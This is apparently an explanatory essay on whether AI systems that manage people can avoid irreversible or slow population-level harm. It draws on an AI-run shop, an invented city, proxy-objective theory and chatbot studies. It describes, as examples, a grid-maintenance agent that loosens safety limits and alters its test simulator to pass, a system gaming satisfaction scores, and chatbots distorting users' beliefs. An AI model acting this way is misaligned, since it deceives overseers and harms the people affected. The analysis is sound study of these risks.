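# Can a powerful AI system avoid irreversible harm to the people it manages, and how could anyone check?

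## What is it for an AI system to manage people, and when is harm irreversible?

An AI system manages people when its decisions partly determine what happens to them, such as who gets a job or a hospital appointment, what rules they work under, and what help they get and how soon. It can harm them through a bad decision that somebody notices. It can also harm them slowly, by making life slightly worse for a great many people while its own performance measures improve, and some of that harm may be irreversible by the time anybody sees it. Whether designers can prevent this, and how anyone could check that they have, are open problems in AI safety.

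### A shop with an AI manager

In April 2026 the San Francisco startup Andon Labs opened a small shop, Andon Market, run by an AI agent named Luna. Andon Labs puts AI systems in charge of real businesses to find out how they fail. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools such as email or a payment card. Luna ran on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the lab leased the premises for three years and gave Luna one goal, to run a shop there at a profit. Luna had a $100,000 budget, a company payment card and internet access.

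Luna picked the stock, set the prices and hours, and hired the staff. NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* reported that month that Luna interviewed about 20 people with its camera off and did not tell them it was an AI unless they asked. It offered some applicants a job after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. Once the shop was running, Luna looked at stills from the security camera, found an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, and tightened the handbook's phone rules. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, told NBC News that this felt "dystopian".

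The dismissal came in August. The staff handbook, which Luna had written, set a formal warning for three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and dismissal for further lateness. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, once opening the shop 68 minutes late. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised a report by the news outlet The Decoder, Luna logged only six of the 17. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the lab as saying that the handbook had "disappeared from Luna's memory".

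Staff at the lab eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules. Luna found them and proposed only a warning. (Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports a formal warning, TechFeed a verbal one.) After a staff member pointed out that the employee had already had written warnings, Luna went through the whole record and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. Humans at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

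Andon Labs, not Luna, has always employed the shop's workers, who have guaranteed pay and full legal protections. At the launch, the lab promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," but added "for now" (Fortune, 2026).

The case mostly shows that an AI agent can already carry out the tasks of managing people, though this one did so unevenly. Luna could hire, watch and warn workers and write rules, but it could not reliably keep a rule in mind for four months. It did not fire workers without mercy, which is the failure people tend to fear. Petersson thought that "a human boss would probably fire them much sooner", though he also worries that developers are training newer models to chase goals more ruthlessly. Each intervention by the lab moved Luna towards the harsher outcome, although people usually expect human review to protect the worker.

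The case is weak evidence for anything broader. It concerns one employee, and the lab's prompts strongly influenced what the system did. When Andon Labs replayed the same situation three times on each of seven models, four recommended dismissal every time and one, GPT-5.6 Terra, never did, so the outcome depended partly on which model the lab had chosen. The model running "Luna" also changed. NBC News found it using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April, but when KQED visited in December for *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, the screen on the counter listed Claude Fable 5.2. Most importantly, the loss fell on an identifiable person on a known date, and an employer was legally responsible for it. Harm from a system that manages a population may have none of those features.

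### From a shop to a city

An agent's objective is whatever its makers set it to achieve. Luna's was to make a profit. The store has not made one, and Andon Labs says it never expected to, because it wants to learn how AI managers behave. Profit was therefore a proxy objective, a measurable score that a system pursues in place of what people care about. Nearly every objective people give a machine is a proxy, because what they care about can rarely be measured directly.

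In a much larger, invented case, a city of one million people puts an AI system in charge of health and daily services. It books appointments, decides which patients a nurse visits and how often, arranges home help, meals and transport, and answers residents' questions at any hour. The city council scores it on residents' satisfaction in surveys and the number of days they spend in hospital. Both measures are sensible, because people who are well looked after tend to say so and tend to stay out of hospital. But neither is the same as health or a good life, and a system can improve both in ways that leave residents worse off.

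Staff at the city council can't read through a million cases the way the lab's staff read through the one at the shop. A resident who gets two nurse visits a year when four would have been better receives no letter about it and, unlike someone who is dismissed, has no clear decision to appeal.

### Worse off than what?

Harming people means leaving them worse off than they would be under some baseline, which is the course of events used for comparison. People often leave the baseline unstated, though the choice of baseline can determine whether something counts as harm.

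Whether the dismissed shop worker was harmed depends on the comparison. The worker was worse off than if they had kept the job, but earned some extra wages compared with working under an ordinary human manager, who on Petersson's account would have acted much sooner. Applying the handbook as written would also have ended the job earlier. *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store*, an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classes the episode as an AI incident because harm occurred, but its machine-written explanation identifies that harm as the money the store lost rather than the worker's loss of a job.

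In the city the same thing happens with numbers. Suppose that older residents have 2,300 serious falls in the system's fifth year.

| Baseline | Falls on the baseline | Falls with the system | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year before the system started | 2,000 | 2,300 | 300 more, so harm |
| The same year without the system, in an ageing city | 2,600 | 2,300 | 300 fewer, so benefit |
| The same year with the best known alternative | 2,100 | 2,300 | 200 more, so harm |

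All three verdicts are correct arithmetic. The middle row is usually the one to start from, because it isolates what the system did from what ageing did. It has two weaknesses, though. Nobody ever observes the city without the system; someone has to estimate it. And its meaning drifts. After ten years the old booking offices have closed and the people who ran them have retired, so switching the system off would bring chaos, and almost any performance looks good next to chaos. The fairer comparison is with a city that never handed its services over, which is harder still to estimate. (Designers who write a baseline into the system's own score, as a penalty for changing the world too much, meet the same choice again.)

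A total can also hide harm to some people. The 300 falls avoided in the middle row might be 500 avoided and 200 caused, and the overall reduction does not resolve the complaint of the 200 people who fell because of the system.

### Degrees of irreversibility

A harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would take longer or impose a greater burden than the people harmed could bear. Death is the clearest example. Most losses are less irreversible than death, and how irreversible they are depends on how much of a burden repair would be, how long it would take, and whether it would reach the same people who suffered the loss.

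A missed appointment can be rebooked with a phone call and a week's wait. A child who falls a year behind in reading can catch up with a lot of tutoring, if it comes soon. Ten years of untreated high blood pressure damages the kidneys, and lowering the pressure afterwards does not repair them.

People also differ in how much financial loss they can absorb. A worker with savings can usually recover from three months without wages, but one without savings may lose their home and then their children's place at school, and repaying the wages a year later will not restore either. Because the same decision can be reversible for one person and irreversible for another, a system that assesses whether a decision can be corrected on appeal needs to consider the circumstances of the person affected.

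A change to an institution can be fully reversible while the harm it did to people is permanent, because the repair may not reach the same people. This is the easiest part to overlook. If the city closes its district clinics and reopens them twelve years later, a planner can truthfully report that the policy was reversed. But the residents who went without care are by then older, sicker or dead, and the reopened clinics serve other people.

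### Why irreversibility calls for extra caution

Economists treat irreversible decisions differently because delaying them leaves time to learn more, which has value even to someone who is not averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974) made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness, and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. In its treatment of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. The argument holds only when there is uncertainty, the decision is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

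Say the city's system proposes to close the district clinics for good and treat everyone from one central hospital. In some agreed unit, the change will prove to be worth either +10 or −8 to residents, with equal chances. If the council decides today, the expected value is

½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) = 1.

That is positive, so an agent that simply maximises expected value goes ahead. But suppose the council could first find out which case it is in. It would then close the clinics only in the good case and do nothing in the bad one:

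½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting now, before subtracting any loss from the delay. If that loss is less than 4, the council should wait, even though the plan looks good on today's evidence.

The same calculation shows how the degree of irreversibility affects the choice. Suppose the council acts now and, in the bad case, can reverse course with a total loss of k, counting both the repair and the harm done in the meantime. Acting now is then worth 5 − k/2. If k is 8, the loss is as large as if the damage were never repaired, and acting now is again worth 1. If k is 0, acting now is worth 5, the same as waiting. The advantage of waiting is therefore k/2, which shrinks as mistakes become easier to repair.

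It also shrinks as the study becomes less reliable. If the council follows the result of a study that is right only four times in five, the plan is worth 3.2 instead of 5. A study no better than a coin toss adds nothing, so the council may as well decide today.

The council could also start with a partial step, which may be its best option. *Information and the concept of option value*, a later analysis of the Arrow-Fisher-Henry idea, found that some of the idea's conclusions need modifying when a decision-maker can take partial steps. Closing the clinics for 2% of residents first would risk a loss of about 0.16 in the bad case. If that trial settled the question, the whole plan would be worth roughly ½ × 10 − ½ × 0.16, or 4.92, and the council would have learned things it could not learn by waiting.

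Inaction can also cause irreversible harm, so it isn't safe by default. The OECD points out that benefits and policy costs can both be irreversible. Money spent on a fishing fleet, for example, can't be recovered because the boats have no other use. Delay can be irreversible too when people need help now. If a new screening programme would prevent 50 deaths a year and the council delays it for two years to study it, 100 people die whom the programme would have saved. In the sum above, those deaths are part of the loss from waiting, which can easily exceed 4. A rule that required the city's system to avoid permanent changes, but counted only the system's own actions, would leave those deaths out.

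### Harm too small to see one person at a time

The option-value argument assumes that the bad case will become apparent, which is doubtful for some harms. One is slow population-level harm, where a small worsening for each person, or a small rise in risk, adds up to a large loss over many people and years. One extra day a year of feeling unwell gives a person little reason to complain, but across a million residents it adds up to about 2,700 years of ill health every year.

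A rise in risk is even harder to see. Suppose something in the way the system runs the city, perhaps fewer routine checks, causes one extra case of a serious illness per thousand residents a year. That is 1,000 people a year, and 10,000 over a decade. If the illness already affected 20 residents per thousand each year, the city now has 21,000 cases a year instead of 20,000. For any one patient, the chance that the system caused the illness is about one in 21, and nothing in the patient's body or records shows whether it did, so none of the 1,000 can trace the cause. A doctor with 2,000 patients can't detect the rise either, because it means seeing about 42 cases a year instead of 40, and chance alone moves the count by about six from one year to the next.

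The trial on 2% of residents does not help much either. Among 20,000 people, the harm would add 20 cases to the usual 400, and chance shifts that count by about 20 in a typical year. Across the whole city, the extra 1,000 cases would be more than chance would explain, but a bad winter or an ageing population can cause a rise of that size too. Someone also has to be counting cases of that illness, and neither of the council's two scores includes them. If the system treats the new patients promptly at home, days in hospital may even fall, and grateful patients may report higher satisfaction.

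Slow harm therefore tends to be irreversible. Each step in the decline is small, and the council could have corrected any of them easily. The delay before anyone notices makes the loss permanent, because each year another thousand people develop an illness that no later correction will undo.

### Good intentions and good effects

Alignment is the task of building an AI system that means well, but researchers use the word in two senses. A system is aligned in intent if it tries to do what the people responsible for it want. It is benign in effect if it leaves people no worse off over the period that matters, whatever it intends. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues for separating the two senses because an aligned system can cause harm by accident or through effects outside its model of the world, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none.

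Suppose the city's AI system has exactly the same goal as the council, healthier residents. It moves routine check-ups from clinics to telephone calls because residents prefer calls and every available study supports the change. Years later, it turns out that doctors used to catch a certain cancer early by noticing patients' skin during clinic visits. People died because of the change, even though the system was aligned in intent.

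For the reverse, imagine that the council tells the system to send nurses according to medical need. The system instead sends them to the people most likely to fill in a satisfaction survey, because that raises its score. Those people happen to be mostly frail, housebound and alone, and they are the ones who need the visits, so residents do better than they would have without the system. The system is benign in effect only by luck, and the benefit would end as soon as different people began answering surveys.

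Großmann separates misalignment from bad outcomes partly because of how evidence works. If any bad outcome proved misalignment, "misaligned" would just mean that something had later gone wrong, and no test beforehand could rule it out. Großmann compares this to negligence law, under which courts judge an act by what a person could have known at the time. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, its makers could fairly have called it aligned. Great harm from language models decades later would not change what the system had been trying to do.

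That seems right as a rule for judging the system or blaming its makers, but it does very little for the residents. Someone whose cancer went unnoticed is no better off because the council and the system acted reasonably, so even a city with good evidence about intentions needs separate evidence about effects. Intentions still matter, and Großmann too counts alignment as an important form of risk control. A system that is trying to help has reason to change course when somebody shows it the cancer figures, whereas a system that is trying to maximize its score has reason to hide them.

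Judging a system by its effects also requires deciding how long to measure them. After one year the telephone check-ups look like a success on any measure the council has, but after ten years they look like a disaster. A claim that the system is benign in effect therefore has no definite meaning until somebody fixes both the period and the baseline. The council has to do this before the results come in, because otherwise it can always pick the pair that makes the system look best.

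## How could pursuing good outcomes for people harm them?

The city council's two scores, reported satisfaction and days in hospital, both measure things that matter to residents. But the system has limited nurses and money, and whatever it uses to raise the scores it can't use for anything else residents care about.

### What the score leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this problem mathematically. A person cares about several goods but can write only some of them into a machine's objective. All the goods draw on shared resources, so once those are fully in use, more of one means less of another. The machine raises its score on that objective step by step and gives no weight to the goods left out.

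Suppose the city's system has ten nurse-hours a week for one street, to divide between treatment that keeps people out of hospital and company for housebound residents. The council counts only the treatment. Welfare is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on treatment and on company, so each extra hour on either does less good than the one before.

| Hours of treatment (counted) | Hours of company (omitted) | Score | Welfare |
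|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Welfare is highest, at 4.47, when the hours are split evenly. A system that maximises the score ends with ten hours of treatment and no company, where welfare is 3.16, about 29% lower. But if the street starts with two hours of treatment and eight of company, moving the first three hours from company to treatment makes residents better off, and a council that evaluates the system at that stage will correctly find that it works. After that, the score keeps rising while welfare falls, slowly at first, with almost two-thirds of the loss coming from the last hour moved.

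Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the machine ever settles on a final state, every good omitted from its score ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted good were any higher, the machine could trade a little of it for something in the score, so it would not have finished. This need not be disastrous, since on the street the lowest level is zero hours and welfare is still 3.16. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which welfare falls below any given level. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted good must be able to fall very far. Under those conditions, maximising any incomplete score eventually does harm, whatever method the machine uses. They illustrate this with a website that recommends content and affects four goods: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement,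 the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two the designers score, total welfare rises for a while, levels off and then drops.

The theorem assumes that the goods compete, and many don't. For example, a system that prevents falls also reduces the fear of falling. The model also assumes a machine that never stops, whereas budgets, laws and nurses who refuse can limit a real one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a score can be reliable for a time. If it counts the goods that currently add most to welfare for the resources they use, and the machine wastes nothing, then small rises in the score do raise welfare. Early success can therefore be real and still be poor evidence about what happens later. They propose holding the omitted goods constant or rewriting the score as circumstances change, but holding goods constant is hard when nobody has listed them.

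Adding items to the score can also backfire if an item is only a means to something else. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a machine gets a large reward for reaching its true goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If its designers also give it a twentieth of that reward for being at a halfway point, it gets the highest average reward by staying there forever. A council that gave credit for completed health assessments as well as for recovery might get a system that keeps assessing the same people indefinitely.

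### Cost as a stand-in for need

Health systems in the United States have used a faulty proxy of this kind on a very large scale. They use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex illnesses for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the largest, using its inputs, its predictions and the later records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital.

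The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, as a stand-in for how much care they needed. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Sicker people generally use more care, but Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less on average than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm therefore ranked them as healthier than they were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above that threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed, the Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

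The algorithm worked at the task its makers had set. It did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, the algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check. Human review did not help much. Doctors saw further information on patients before deciding whom to enrol, yet 19.2% of the people enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that filled the places at random among patients with similar scores.

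Changing the target helped far more. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new predictors in the same way on the hospital's data. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the predictor was trained to predict cost and 26.7% Black when it was trained to predict chronic conditions. NIHCM, a US health-care research foundation, reports that including the number of chronic illnesses in the prediction reduced the bias by 84%. *Common healthcare algorithm biased reduces care for black patients*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on nearly 3.7 million insured patients.

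The study is strong evidence about who got extra care, but it did not measure how many people became sicker or died because the algorithm did not select them for it. It is also only a partial test of the omitted-goods model, because the algorithm made predictions and was not built to raise or lower costs. A system rewarded for low costs could do worse, because it would be rewarded for leaving patients underserved, and their low bills would then seem to confirm that they were healthy. The city's count of hospital days has the same weakness, because it treats a resident who never reaches the hospital as a success, even if the transport didn't come or the resident has given up asking.

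### How much would a safe score have to specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that patching the score, for example by measuring illness instead of cost or adding hours of company, can't keep up with a sufficiently capable system. They study outcome-based objectives, which reward a system for what it brings about, regardless of how. These objectives appeal to designers, who can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. The alternative is to judge the actions themselves, as developers do when they train a system to imitate people.

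One example is an AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. To reduce outages, the agent loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Anyone who notices this trick can forbid it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

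Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an average result below some chosen threshold between two reference points. The higher point, the "contemporary value", is the best average result available to a system that knows nothing about the world or about what people want. Such a system is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that just falls over. The lower point, the "primordial value", is the best average result when a highly capable system pursues a goal unrelated to what people want. They expect this to be much worse, because a capable system can rearrange the world and most rearrangements are bad for people. Under this definition, a catastrophe can be much less severe than extinction. If the threshold is high, it could mean only that the city's residents do worse than they would have if the system had never acted.

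Their Theorem 1 states how much an objective must convey about people's true preferences if the system pursuing it is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D(threshold, base) ÷ attainability

The base is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Attainability is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might turn out to be, and taken for the outcome where that chance is highest. D is a standard measure of how different two biased coins are (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a threshold t and a base b, in bits,

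D = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

With a threshold of 0.5 and a base of 0.01, D is 2.82 − 0.49, or about 2.33 bits. The objective must then contain at least 2.3 million bits if attainability is one in a million, and at least 2.3 billion bits (about 290 megabytes) if it is one in a billion.

The division by attainability arises because the designers have to rank outcomes before anyone knows which will be possible. An "outcome" in this theory is a whole history, such as everything that happens in the city over ten years. The system goes down the ranking until it comes to an outcome it can reach. If it can reach only one in a million, the ranking has to be good for about its first million places, and each place requires 2.33 bits. Attainability affects the total far more than the other numbers do. A base ten times lower raises the requirement per place only to 3.98 bits, while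 attainability ten times lower raises the total tenfold.

The 290 megabytes are equivalent to about 50 million words of plain text. Developers train large language models on trillions of words, but most of that text is not about what people want, which is the only information the theorem counts. Direct feedback is a stricter comparison, since a choice between two options conveys at most one bit. Supplying 2.3 billion bits this way would require each of the city's million residents to answer one question a day for more than six years. If the attainability were one in a million, each resident would have to answer at least two or three questions in total. The requirement could therefore be a short survey or an unreasonable burden, depending on the attainability, which nobody has estimated for a real system.

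Marklund and colleagues have much larger amounts of information in mind. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, which would certainly be prohibitive. But for each place in the ranking to require a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the base would have to be about one divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. They offer the terabytes as an illustration, but their case that the requirement is prohibitive depends mostly on that figure.

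The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of every other. A system that learns that one history of the city is terrible would then learn nothing about an otherwise identical history in which a bus comes a minute later. If that were true, an objective could only be an enormous list of outcomes and their values. But real preferences have patterns, so a system that has learned that people dislike pain can apply this to new situations.

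Theorem 2 partly fixes this by sorting outcomes into groups of equally good ones. Learning how good one outcome is then settles how good the rest of its group is, although nothing carries over to other groups. The formula is the same, except that attainability is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance would still be tiny, but their argument covers a special case in which a system can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them. For broad groups, a tiny chance is hard to believe. "Nearly everyone in the city is healthy and runs their own life" describes a vast number of histories, and a very capable system could presumably reach at least one of them in most circumstances. If the chance is one half, the minimum drops to less than five bits.

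Five bits would not be enough to make the system safe. The theorem gives a minimum, and it assumes that the system already knows which histories belong in which group. Teaching it that may be most of the difficulty. So the mathematics does not establish that a safe objective is out of reach. The paper argues more convincingly that risk comes from competence, since a system that can do very little can't do much harm with a bad score. The results also assume that designers fix the objective once and that the system maximises it fully. Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitably limited system can improve on the contemporary value, and they suggest updating the objective as the system learns.

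### Skills that people stop using

Even a modest system can cause losses that its scores don't measure, such as a loss of skill. Suppose that before the system arrived, residents and nurses made the right decision about medicines 90% of the time. The system is right 95% of the time, so people come to rely on it, and after five years people deciding without it are right only 70% of the time. If the system handles 99 decisions in 100, overall accuracy is 94.75%, and the council sees a clear improvement. Overall accuracy would fall below the old 90% only if the system were unavailable for more than a fifth of decisions.

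The loss appears when the system breaks down for a week, or when the council tries to switch it off. The council can formally go back to the old arrangement, but doing so would now get it only to 70%.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a similar loss across a whole society. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. Investors, for example, need to know how shares differ from government bonds and how much risk they can tolerate (MIT Stone Center, *AI and Collective Knowledge*, 2026). People usually learn both kinds of knowledge together, and their effort adds a little to what everyone knows. A nurse who works out why one patient is dizzy also learns something about dizziness and tells colleagues.

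When an AI system gives people advice suited to their own situation, they have much less reason to make the effort to learn for themselves, so they stop replenishing the knowledge they share. In a theoretical model of this effect, if people readily cut back their effort and the AI's accuracy passes a certain threshold, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though the personal advice remains excellent. Beyond some point, more accurate advice therefore leaves people worse off.

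*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) raises several objections to the model. The collapse depends on how readily people cut their effort, which nobody has measured. The model also assumes AI can't produce general knowledge, which already looks wrong. And people have long raised similar alarms about new technologies. These are good reasons to doubt a general collapse, but they are less reassuring for the city, because when the system is down, a nurse can't use the knowledge it produces.

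Losing a skill isn't always a harm. Few people can now navigate by the stars, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. The loss matters when people will need the skill again, or when they need it to judge the system's work. The second case is more worrying, because nurses who can no longer recognize a bad care plan can't report it.

According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), generative AI can support people's development when its designers build it carefully and structure how people use it, but can harm learning otherwise. The city's scores do not reward the system for providing that structure. A resident who wants to know whether two pills are safe together will probably be more satisfied with an immediate answer than with a lesson.

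### One error, everywhere at once

Suppose 1,000 nurses each look after 1,000 residents, and each nurse has their own rule for when a fever needs a doctor. If each rule has a 1% chance of being dangerous, an average of ten nurses will use a dangerous rule, exposing 10,000 residents. Now suppose one system applies a single rule to everybody, again with a 1% chance that the rule is dangerous. The average number of residents exposed is still 10,000, but there is now a 99% chance that nobody is exposed and a 1% chance that all one million are.

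Two risks can have the same average harm but very different consequences. The city's hospitals could probably cope with the patients of ten bad nurses, but not with those of a thousand. Ten bad nurses are also easier to notice, because their patients do worse than people in the next street and somebody may ask why. If the whole city lives under the same bad rule, there are no unaffected neighbours for comparison. The council also can't learn much from a clean record, because that is the most likely result whether the chance of a citywide error is 1% or one in a million.

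When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture", and it can arise from sensible choices. In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan constructed cases in which every firm gains by switching to a shared hiring algorithm slightly more accurate than its own judgement, but the firms together hire worse people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes that loss as modest and confined to particular conditions, and argues that monoculture is generally less harmful than its critics suppose.

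They mainly argue against the fear that an applicant whom one algorithm rejects will be shut out everywhere. The number of jobs is the same either way, they say, so the same number of people end up without one. That argument holds for anything in fixed supply, perhaps including nurse visits. It doesn't apply to the fever rule, because the number of people a bad rule can injure isn't fixed.

Some of their other points do apply to the city. People make correlated errors too, so 1,000 nurses who trained at the same college do not judge independently. One algorithm may also be easier to audit than many. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of hiring, a shared ranking did best when it averaged every firm's independent estimate of each candidate. Separate rankings did slightly worse, and a shared ranking based on a single estimate did worst. The council could therefore keep one system and still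 draw on several independent judgements.

Models bought from different companies may still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

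Some of that agreement is harmless, since good models should agree about who is unsuited to a job, and even independent judges will be drawn to the same tempting wrong answer. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any measure of excessive agreement depends on how one assumes independent models would behave, and on which models and questions one includes. It is also possible to find independent judgement. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. The council would have to look for such models deliberately and test how often they are wrong about the same people.

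Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it may stop people from trying alternatives. Suppose that home exercise prevents more falls than grab rails do, but happens to do poorly among the first few hundred residents who try it. A system that always books whatever looks best will stop offering exercise, so it will never collect the evidence that would correct its mistake. If twenty districts had each been learning separately, exercise would probably have done well in some of them, and the others could have copied it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a related theoretical result, that replacing specialised local systems for pooling information with a single global one worsens learning about at least one thing.

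Some algorithms solve this by favouring options about which little is known. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that companies would adopt them widely, because current customers would be worse off so that later ones could benefit from what was learned. A city council is better placed because it serves both current and future residents and can require some experimentation. But experimenting would probably lower its scores at first, and the system has no reason to propose it. Neither score counts the falls that exercise would have prevented as a loss, because the city never found out that exercise could have prevented them.

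## What harm to people has been measured so far?

The city is invented, so the evidence has to come from what real AI systems already do, such as answering questions, keeping people company, teaching and judging work. Researchers have studied all of these, some far more rigorously than others. The results are mixed, and some of the most striking figures don't measure harm itself.

### Chat assistants

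Like a chatbot, the city's system answers residents' questions at any hour. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025 to find out how such exchanges can go wrong. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer, when they wrote the paper.

The paper defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are wrong, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, push them into ranking economic needs above wildlife, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't say what they think.

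A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning a conversation's potential to have one of these effects. One Claude model removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then graded the potential for each of the three effects in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, the potential is mild if the AI fails to correct a small factual error and severe if it confirms a delusion or makes up information. For actions, it is severe if the user hands over many decisions in several areas of life.

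The most common severe form was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a hundred million conversations a day would include 76,000 cases. If every resident of the city had one conversation a day, there would be 760 cases a day, although the average resident would go more than three and a half years between them. In practice, the cases would cluster. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, they found some disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software.

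An interaction can have disempowerment potential without causing harm. For example, a doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands their own body, so every consultation has this potential, yet most patients are better off for it. The researchers therefore also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures lower bounds because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

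Even those figures have no baseline for what would have happened without Claude. For example, some users came to believe, with Claude's encouragement, that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them. Some of them might otherwise have found the same encouragement on an internet forum, and others might have dropped the idea. The study can't show how many would have done each.

The grading is also a weak point, because even small errors matter when severe cases are this rare. If the model wrongly graded one in every 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. In the validation test, more than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's, but a moderate case graded as severe would meet that standard. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

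In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talk about can't fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but people may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings. Anthropic has since replaced those models, so the 2025 rates may no longer hold.

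The ratings matter more for the city than the trend does, because the council scores its system on satisfaction. Users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, and above-average ratings to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words in a way that went against their values, which often showed up as regret. A satisfaction score therefore seems to reflect only the harm that people recognise.

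That result is limited because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. It also doesn't show that training on people's preferences makes the problem worse. The researchers used 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies to test a model of the kind that developers use to score answers during training. Picking the answers it scored highest didn't make such replies much more or less common.

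### Companions

A council short of nursing time might offer lonely residents a chatbot to talk to. Two studies bear on whether this is a good idea, and at first they seem to disagree.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey. The researchers asked how large a part chatting played in daily life, how much people used the app for company and how much they confided in it. People who reported more of any of these at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

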